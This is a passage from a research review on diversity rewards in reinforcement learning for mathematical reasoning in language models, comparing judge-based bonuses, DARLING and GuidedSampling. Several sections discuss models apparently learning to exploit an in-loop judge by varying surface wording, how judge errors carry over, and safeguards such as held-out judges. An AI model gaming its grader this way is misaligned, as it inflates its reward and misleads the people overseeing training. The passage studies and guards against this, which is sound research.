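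The in-loop scores fit this explanation less well. A model that had learned to fool its judge should score clearly higher with that judge than a model trained without it. The 1/√n model scored slightly below GRPO (1.657 against 1.702), the 1/n model was level with it, and the smoothed bonus was ahead by 0.08. When Lee and colleagues repeated plain GRPO with three random seeds, its coverage varied with a standard deviation of 0.09, so a lead of 0.08 could easily be chance. At most, the model used fewer real strategies than the GRPO model, and surface variation that fooled the judge kept its in-loop count about the same.

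Another part of the paper weakens the argument from the reversal by showing that two judges can change places simply because training has changed how the solutions are written. Claude Sonnet 5 rescored the earlier 3B models, none of which had trained against a language-model judge. It found fewer strategies than GPT-5.2 in the untrained model (2.129 against 2.302) but more in the model trained with DIVER's text score (1.756 against 1.519). This reversal is about the same size as the ones in the table, and it can't come from exploiting either judge. However, it occurred in only one of the three diversity-trained models, whereas the judge bonus produced a reversal in all three.

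Qwen scores for DIVER's text model would help to separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report them. If the Qwen judge also found more strategies than GPT-5.2 in that model's outputs, the reversal would probably come from surface variation of any kind. If it did not, training against Qwen would be the likelier cause.

Faster learning could explain some of the lost coverage. Plain GRPO had a pass@1 of 27.8% and a coverage of 1.786 after 100 steps, and 31.4% and 1.450 after 200. If coverage falls steadily as accuracy rises, a GRPO model with a pass@1 of about 29.5% would have a coverage of about 1.62. The judge-trained models are 0.13 to 0.18 below that and 0.29 to 0.36 below GRPO at 100 steps. Faster learning may therefore account for about half of the gap at 100 steps. This estimate rests on single runs, and pass@1 varied by 0.8 points between seeds.

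The paper's robustness checks (repeated seeds, 200-step runs and a second held-out judge) cover GRPO, DQO and DIVER but not the judge bonus. The judge bonus has one run per formula on one model, although Lee and colleagues also tried other smoothing constants and found no difference in how well coverage held up. They name the single model size as a limitation. The bonus consistently failed to preserve strategies across the runs, but the cause is uncertain.

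### A weak signal with many errors in it

A bonus can also fail because it is too small. In the toy model from the opening section, one update without a bonus raises the quadratic formula's score by 0.12 and factoring's by 0.04.

With a perfect judge and groups of eight, a 1/√n bonus for correct rollouts averages 0.45 for those that use the quadratic formula and 0.70 for those that factor, because the quadratic formula is usually used by several rollouts in a group. If the bonus counts as much as correctness, the quadratic formula's score rises by 0.144 and factoring's by 0.098. Factoring does better than it did without the bonus, but the gap still widens. To prevent that, the bonus would have to weigh about two and a half times as much as correctness, or slightly more than correctness if it were 1/n.

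DIVER caps its bonus and reduces its weight during training, so the judge bonus was probably well below those levels. If so, even a perfect judge would only have slowed the narrowing.

Also, in many groups all the correct rollouts use the same strategy, so the bonus doesn't favour any of them. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways and uses the rarer one 9% of the time, which gives a coverage of about 1.8, close to the GRPO model's. If a group has four correct rollouts, there is a 69% chance that all four use the common strategy, and a perfect judge then gives them all the same bonus.

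A judge that makes mistakes favours some correct rollouts over others even when they all use the same strategy. If it wrongly splits one in five of these uniform groups, the bonus separates correct rollouts by mistake in 14% of all groups and for a good reason in about 31%. Errors would then account for roughly 30% of the groups in which the bonus separates correct rollouts. If the rarer strategy falls to 3%, errors account for about 60%. As the model's range of strategies narrows, more of the bonus comes from the judge's mistakes, so the bonus can keep rewarding differences in wording even when it gives the model little real signal about strategies.

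In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and scientific questions with a language-model judge, and measured the share of groups in which every response received the same reward. The same measurement, applied only to the bonuses of correct rollouts, would show how often the Qwen judge rewarded one correct solution more than another.

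Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's ability to distinguish between responses matters as much as its accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B graded each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, it agreed less with stronger models in all four settings where they measured agreement. The models trained on these grades still scored better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the finer scale, which left fewer responses tied.

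### How this fits with the gains from DARLING and Uniqueness-Aware RL

The failed experiment and the successful ones differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Lee and colleagues | DARLING in mathematics (Li and colleagues) | Uniqueness-Aware RL (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 3 billion parameters, base | 4 and 14 billion, base | 7 and 8 billion, instruction-tuned |
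| Judge | Prompted model, 35 billion | Trained classifier, 4 billion | Prompted models, 32 and 72 billion |
| Effect of class size | Adds a bonus to correct answers | Multiplies the reward | Divides the advantage |
| Training length | 100 steps | Ten passes over 10,000 problems | Not among the listed settings |
| Strategies counted after training | By two language models, on 150 problems | Not counted | By hand, on 20 problems, against the untrained model |

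Much of the apparent conflict comes from the last row. Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found higher pass@k, while Lee and colleagues found fewer strategies. The same model can show both results, and the judge-bonus runs did, apart from one small drop in pass@32. The hand count by Hu and colleagues can't resolve the conflict because it has no GRPO baseline.

The size of the gains still needs an explanation. At 32 attempts, DARLING was about eight points ahead of GRPO on the 4B model, while the best judge bonus was less than two points ahead. The difference in benchmarks probably doesn't explain all of that gap.

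The way class size enters the reward is a strong candidate for why two of the methods succeeded and one failed. In the toy model, again with a perfect judge, DARLING leaves the quadratic formula's score unchanged and raises factoring's by 0.08, so the gap closes. Uniqueness-Aware RL with α = 1 still lets the gap grow, but at about a quarter of the rate under GRPO. An additive 1/√n bonus weighted as heavily as correctness would allow more than half the growth seen under GRPO. The two successful methods therefore discourage repetition more strongly than the failed one did. This also increases the effect of the judge's errors, so the extra diversity may not be real.

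The strength of the judge is a less likely explanation, if size is a guide. The in-loop Qwen model was about twelve times as large as the model it judged, a higher ratio than in any of the Uniqueness-Aware RL runs. DARLING's classifier was no larger than the smaller of its two models. The judges' accuracy is harder to compare, because none of the three papers reports a human check of the judge that set its reward in mathematics.

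Training length could matter too, because a rare strategy needs many chances to appear before training can reinforce it. DARLING's ten passes cover 100,000 groups of rollouts, while the 100 steps of the judge-bonus runs cover 12,800 if the listed batch size of 128 counts problems. However, when Lee and colleagues extended three of their other methods to 200 steps, coverage kept falling for all three.

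They single out one difference, model size, for further testing. The larger of their two untrained models had the lower coverage, so there is no sign that a larger model starts with more strategies to protect. But that comparison is not evidence about models with 14 billion parameters or more.

No experiment has varied one of these factors while holding the rest fixed and counting strategies with a held-out judge. A cheaper first step would be to use GPT-5.2 and the published prompt to score finished models from DARLING and Uniqueness-Aware RL, along with their GRPO baselines. The judging would cost about $7 per model, less than almost any training run.

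### Which of a judge's errors carry over to new problems

A judge's mistake about one pair of solutions does little harm if the model learns something only about that pair, but far more if the model learns a general habit. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this difference in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, with 814 training runs on a simpler task than sorting strategies.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, and they tested the models on about 750 others. The grader was sometimes an answer key, sometimes a language model, and sometimes a set of verdicts the researchers had edited by hand.

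When the grader's errors were specific to single answers, the model mostly learned to exploit them only on the training questions. In one test, the grader accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, so the model had found and memorised wrong answers that the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the model's wrong answers, the rate expected from chance.

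The judge's errors about a whole kind of question did carry over to the trained model. Twelve of the training questions that Llama answered correctly asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. A strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of questions about the 187 former-state capitals that it had known before training. None of these capitals had been in the training set.

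To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused to answer 31% of new questions about the capitals of former states when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them. Llama usually gave the right capital when they blocked the words "I don't know", so it had not forgotten the capitals.

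The model can also exaggerate the judge's bias. A judge based on OLMo-2-13B rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of questions about present-day states.

Preferences about the form of an answer also carried over. When a grader favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Yue and Vance explain that a model can apply such a preference to any question, because form does not depend on what is asked.

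The same reasoning suggests which mistakes matter for an equivalence judge. If a judge wrongly separates two solutions to one geometry problem, the effect should mostly be limited to that problem. If it tends to treat a final check, a change of notation or a longer explanation as a new method, the model can exploit that on every problem. Lee and colleagues encountered such mistakes before they refined their judge's prompt. DARLING's Llama model showed a similar pattern on open-ended requests, giving the same shop or number with different justifications.

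Consistent mistakes in the other direction could make a model lose a strategy. A judge that always merged coordinate geometry with trigonometry would never give extra credit for using both. The harm should be milder than in the experiment on capitals, since a correct solution in a large class still earns its reward for correctness. DARLING is a partial exception, because its credit for a correct answer falls towards zero as the class fills the group.

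The judge-bonus experiment measured coverage on 150 problems from the MATH training set, which also supplied the training problems, and the paper doesn't specify whether the training runs excluded those 150. If the runs included them, some of the difference between the two judges could come from tricks that the model memorised for particular problems and would not use elsewhere.

The link from factual questions to mathematical strategies is an inference. In the experiment by Yue and Vance, answers were at most 32 tokens long, and a strong penalty kept the models close to their starting points. Its weight was 0.2, compared with 0.001 in the experiments of Lee and colleagues and Hu and colleagues. Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same kind of error carries over to longer, open-ended writing. Their one test of this, on a task about refusing requests, was inconclusive because the judges'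 rejections did not cluster by category.

### Safeguards

Researchers have several ways to limit this problem, but they have tried few of them with a judge that sorts strategies.

The design that failed gave the bonus only to correct rollouts. That rule can't stop a model from presenting one correct method in several ways, because every version is correct.

A held-out judge has helped detect when a model exploits the training judge's blind spots. Without GPT-5.2, the judge-bonus runs would have looked about as diverse as GRPO and slightly more accurate. But the held-out score is hard to interpret on its own, because two judges' scores can differ by 0.27 on a model trained with neither. It makes more sense to compare the gap between the judges with the same gap for a GRPO model, and to use a second held-out judge. The two judges in the experiment shared a prompt, so any weakness in its wording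 would affect both. None of these studies used the held-out score to adjust training, for example by stopping when the order of the judges' scores reversed. That rule would have ended the 1/√n run after a few steps.

Accuracy on a fixed set of solutions is an imperfect guide for choosing a judge before training. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a judge graded existing medical and scientific answers and how good the trained model became. A more specific test for strategies would reword solutions without changing the method and check which rewordings the judge counts as new. Lee and colleagues used such rewrites to show flaws in word and embedding distances, but they report no such test of the Qwen judge. The test would target errors in which the judge mistakes new wording for a new method, which are the most likely to carry over to new problems.

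A stronger in-loop judge may cost less than Lee and colleagues assumed. Their $7 evaluation uses three to nine GPT-5.2 queries for each of the 150 problems, or about half a cent to a cent and a half per query. Sorting 12,800 training groups at that price would cost roughly $70 to $200. Immediate answers would cost more than the batch service they used, and another model would have to serve as the held-out judge. Training with the stronger judge would at least test whether the failure depends on the Qwen judge.

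Human labels would be the most direct way to settle whether the model exploited its judge, but nobody has reported any for the judge-bonus models. The 80 pairs that students labelled came from three untrained models. A small study could take pairs from the 1/√n model that Qwen separated and GPT-5.2 merged. If people also merged most of them, the case for exploitation would be much stronger, and if they separated most of them, the held-out judge would be at fault. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Each pair would need several labels, because people often disagree about such pairs, especially in geometry.

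Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and Yue and Vance found that theirs mostly made the same ones. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Training with a majority vote of five judges still led the two models to refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

Combining two judges may be more promising for strategies. On the pairs that students labelled, GPT-5.2 erred mostly on disputed cases and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly on clear ones, so they can have shared at most 7 of the 12 errors each made. Counting two solutions as different only when both judges do would remove some false classes but miss more real differences. None of the studies of strategy judges has trained a model with this rule, and a model trained that way could still learn to exploit the errors both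 judges make.

The model's solutions change during training while the judge stays the same, so researchers could retrain the judge during the run. At intervals, they could collect new rollouts, have people or a stronger model label the pairs on which the judges disagree, and update the in-loop judge. This suits DARLING best because its classifier is small and already learns from labelled pairs. For a prompted judge, they could add the latest tricks to the list of differences that don't justify a new class. Lee and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues all kept their judges fixed, so it isn't known whether a retrained judge could keep up with a model that is learning from the judge's mistakes.

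## When several strategies lead to better answers

A wider range of strategies could help both when the model is used and during training. Someone who samples several answers and picks one is more likely to have a right answer among them if the samples don't all depend on the same idea. During training, an unusual attempt could solve a problem that the model's usual method can't, and reinforcement could then make that solution more common. The evidence is stronger for the benefit during use, because Lee and colleagues isolated it in a controlled experiment.

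### Four samples, one idea

Suppose strategies A and B each solve 60% of problems, and A's success on a problem is independent of B's. Suppose also that samples of the same strategy always succeed or fail together. Four samples of A then include a right answer for 60% of problems, the same as one sample. Two samples of A and two of B include a right answer unless both strategies fail, which happens on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of problems, so they include one for 84%.

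The user still has to find the right answer among the samples. Unit tests can do this for a program, but for other tasks the user may have to take a majority vote. On the 36% of problems where both strategies are right, the right answer wins the vote. On another 48%, exactly one strategy is right, so two of the four samples are right. If the two wrong samples give different answers, the right answer still wins, and the vote is correct on 84% of problems. If they give the same wrong answer, the vote is tied, and breaking ties at random gives 36% + 24% = 60%, the same as using A alone.

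### A controlled test at equal quality

Lee and colleagues tested the effect on real models, using their set of mathematics problems that allow at least three strategies. GPT-5.2 had written a plan for each strategy, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini each followed every plan several times. The researchers then assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that covered one, two or four plans, with equally many solutions from each. They picked the plans at random, so a solution in a one-plan set was as likely to be right, on average, as one in a four-plan set.

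They scored each set in three ways. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over the final answers. Best-of-N uses a second model, here Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, to grade every step of each solution, then takes the answer from the solution whose lowest step grade is highest. The third score is pass@k. The table gives the results for sets of 16.

| Model | Scoring | One strategy | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
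| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority vote | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| | Best-of-N | 67.0% | 70.9% | 72.7% |
| | Pass@16 | 81.7% | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Majority vote | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| | Best-of-N | 46.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| | Pass@16 | 69.3% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority vote | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| | Best-of-N | 72.6% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| | Pass@16 | 83.9% | 87.3% | 89.2% |

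Across all three set sizes, solutions from four strategies scored 4.5 to 12.4 points higher than solutions from one. Many of the 95% intervals for the separate scores overlap, but when Lee and colleagues compared the sets problem by problem, the gain was significant in every setting. Using four strategies helped about as much as doubling the number of samples. Eight solutions from four strategies beat sixteen from one in eight of the nine combinations of model and scoring method. With Llama and majority voting, even four solutions from four strategies (45.6%) matched sixteen from one.

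Mixing plans can't lower the average pass@k in this design, so the experiment shows only how much mixing adds. Suppose one plan solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. Picking one plan at random and sampling it four times gives at least one right answer 67% of the time, while sampling each plan twice does so 99% of the time. If both plans work equally often, mixing changes nothing. Mixing can lower the accuracy of majority voting, though, because several unreliable plans that lead to the same wrong answer can outvote a good one. The gains in voting and best-of-N are therefore more informative.

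The one-strategy sets are a weak stand-in for ordinary sampling, though. A model left to itself often uses the method it handles best and sometimes uses others, rather than picking a plan at random. The plans were also unusually good, since the researchers had kept only those that led a small model to a right answer at least once in eight attempts.

Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with ideas that GPT-4o-mini generated for itself. Four ideas still beat one, but by 1.2 to 2.5 points, compared with 5.1 to 6.4 points when the same model used GPT-5.2's plans. The gain was significant in every setting except best-of-N with 16 solutions. With majority voting over 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.8%. The model's own ideas probably overlap more than the checked plans do, which would leave less to gain from mixing them.

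### Strategies within the model's reach

A strategy that the model can't carry out wastes samples. Suppose that samples are independent and that, on some problem, strategy A succeeds 30% of the time and strategy B succeeds 2% of the time. Four samples of A include at least one right answer 76% of the time. Replacing two of them with samples of B lowers that to 53%.

Lee and colleagues call a strategy reachable if the model can solve the problem by following it. To test whether reachability matters, they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on different sets of worked examples. Each example in the first set solved a problem by three different strategies, while each example in the second used one strategy written up in three formats. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote both sets, and the researchers kept only problems whose solutions were all correct. When asked for a single solution, the two models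 were about equally accurate, at 69.0% and 68.3%.

The two models differed more when they wrote three solutions in one response. On OlympiadBench, the strategy-trained model's solutions were right 67.6% of the time on average, against 55.5% for the format-trained model. The gap was smaller for the share of problems with at least one right solution, 69.8% against 65.8%. On AIME, the strategy-trained model had at least one right solution on one fewer question out of 60. On OlympiadBench, its average is so close to its share of problems solved that its three solutions must nearly always have succeeded or failed together, like the four samples of A. Most of its advantage there therefore came from getting all three solutions right more often. Unlike separate samples, later solutions in a response can also build on earlier ones.

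On problems whose alternative strategies Qwen3-4B could carry out, the strategy-trained model was 11.7 points more accurate than the format-trained one. To find problems whose alternative strategies it couldn't carry out, the researchers repeated their filtering with a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, and kept the problems that passed only with that model. The advantage on these problems was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.5. There were only 30 of them, and they are probably harder in other ways too. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the smaller gain, because gains grew with difficulty on the problems whose alternatives Qwen3-4B could carry out.

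### Asking for a different idea

A user can also get varied solutions by asking for them, without retraining the model. *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) does this in two phases. In the first, the model lists theorems or concepts that might help with the problem, generating each one with the list so far as input, until it reaches a limit or has nothing to add. In the second, it writes several full solutions for each concept.

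Handa and colleagues' main example asks for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). In 1,000 ordinary samples, the model used the AM–GM inequality (an average is at least as large as the geometric mean) 892 times and consistently got the wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, it used the inequality 77 times and different theorems in the other samples. AM–GM can solve this problem. Applied to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1, it gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|. Adding the same bound for y shows that the fraction is at most 1/4, which x = 1 and y = −1 achieve. Handa and colleagues blame the repeated use of one theorem, but the model also failed to carry out a workable strategy, so better execution would have been a remedy as well as changing strategy.

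Averaged over three models and four benchmarks, GuidedSampling reached a pass@50 of 60.2%, against 48.2% for ordinary sampling. It used about 105 model calls instead of 100, because naming the concepts takes extra calls. The gains were largest on MATH (21.8 points) and smallest on OlympiadBench (3.1 points). These gains are somewhat overstated because Handa and colleagues chose the number of concepts that scored best in each test. Using more concepts leaves fewer attempts at each, only five if 100 solutions are spread over 20 concepts. In most cases, accuracy rose at first as they added concepts, then fell.

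One of the largest single gains, Gemma-3-27B's rise from 70.2% to 92.4% on GPQA-Diamond, is hard to interpret because the benchmark's graduate-level science questions have four answer options. Any 50 attempts that cover all four options include the right one, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound.

The number of concepts doesn't track the gains well either. On MATH, where accuracy improved most, the average number of distinct concepts per problem rose only from 3.54 to 3.66. The count therefore can't confirm that variety caused the gains, but it doesn't rule that out, because it doesn't measure how evenly the samples are spread, which changed drastically in the AM–GM example.

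GuidedSampling also failed when the model generated few concepts. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Qwen2.5-3B generated an average of 1.13 distinct concepts per problem and did worse than with ordinary sampling. When Handa and colleagues gave it concepts from Llama-3.2-3B, which generated 7.58 on average, its pass@50 was 3.65 points better than with ordinary sampling. On commonsense questions, where there are few theorems to name, GuidedSampling lowered pass@50 from 98.9% to 95.7%.

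Choosing an answer remained the weak point. With majority voting, GuidedSampling averaged 35.9% and ordinary sampling 32.8%. GuidedSampling won in three of the eight settings, tied in one and lost in four, according to the reported figures, though Handa and colleagues count four wins. Its average is higher because it won by 25 points for Llama on HumanEval and by 13 points for Qwen on MATH. Prompting for variety is therefore most useful when a program can check the answers, as with the mixed set of A and B.

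### Does variety help training find new solutions?

Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that "explicitly optimizing for diversity catalyzes exploration" and that this exploration produces better answers. Their main evidence in mathematics is that DARLING beat GRPO at pass@1 as well as at pass@k for larger k.

The reasoning behind the claim is sound. Suppose that on some training problem strategy A always fails and B always works. If the model uses B in 5% of its rollouts, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one success. At 20%, the chance is 83%. GRPO learns nothing from the other groups, which contain only failures. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) also argues for varied rollouts because they make a group more likely to contain both successes and failures. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement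 Learning* (2025) adds that finding several good solutions slows the later loss of variety, because the model can improve its reward without putting all its probability on one of them.

But DARLING doesn't reward exploration directly. Its reward is correctness times diversity, so wrong answers get zero however varied they are. It also gives no bonus over plain GRPO when the model first solves a problem. Suppose one rollout in eight is correct. If no other rollout used its strategy, its reward is 1 × 1 = 1, the same as under GRPO. If three of the seven failures used the same strategy, its reward drops to 4/7. A model that has just made a familiar method work for the first time therefore gets less reward than it would under GRPO.

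DARLING favours rare strategies over common ones only in groups with several right answers. This suggests a simpler explanation for the gains, which is that the reward mainly changes which correct answers training reinforces. A strategy that the model already used occasionally becomes more common, and accuracy rises on test problems where that strategy is more reliable. The model doesn't have to discover new strategies during training. Li and colleagues describe their method as weighting rewards without changing how training data is generated, and Hu and colleagues describe theirs as giving more of the learning signal to correct but rare strategies.

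The two explanations overlap, because a strategy that becomes more common on one problem may also appear more often on others. If the model learns to factor on easy quadratics, it may try factoring on a harder problem where the quadratic formula had failed. That would be indirect exploration, and it would work only for strategies the model is capable of using.

The existing results don't cleanly separate the explanations. The judge-bonus runs by Lee and colleagues showed that better accuracy doesn't require a wider range of strategies. However, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, which only redistributes the training signal among correct answers, raised pass@k but left pass@1 about the same. If DARLING only redistributed the signal, one might expect the same pattern, but it improved pass@1 too. The models and training data differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

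*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that variety among failures matters. During training, the model improved much more on problems where a group's wrong answers differed than on problems where they agreed. Its method, built on this finding, penalizes wrong rollouts more heavily when they all make the same error. But agreement on a wrong answer may simply reflect a firm misconception, which is hard to train away however varied the rollouts are.

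A more direct way to explore is to change what the model samples. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), the model first proposes several distinct approaches to a training problem, either as a list with probabilities or as paths in a tree, and then writes solutions. This applies the idea behind GuidedSampling to generating training data. It can produce a correct solution to a problem where ordinary samples all fail, whereas weighting rewards can only reinforce a correct solution after it has been sampled.

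Two additions to a DARLING run would help to decide between the explanations. The first is a control that randomly shuffles the diversity scores among the correct rollouts in each group. The rewards would keep the same sizes but no longer depend on the strategies used, so if the control matched DARLING's accuracy, the judge's verdicts weren't the cause. The second is a record of the training problems on which all eight rollouts failed in the first pass. If DARLING explores better than GRPO, it should solve more of those problems in the remaining nine passes, and the first correct rollouts should use strategies that the failed ones didn't.
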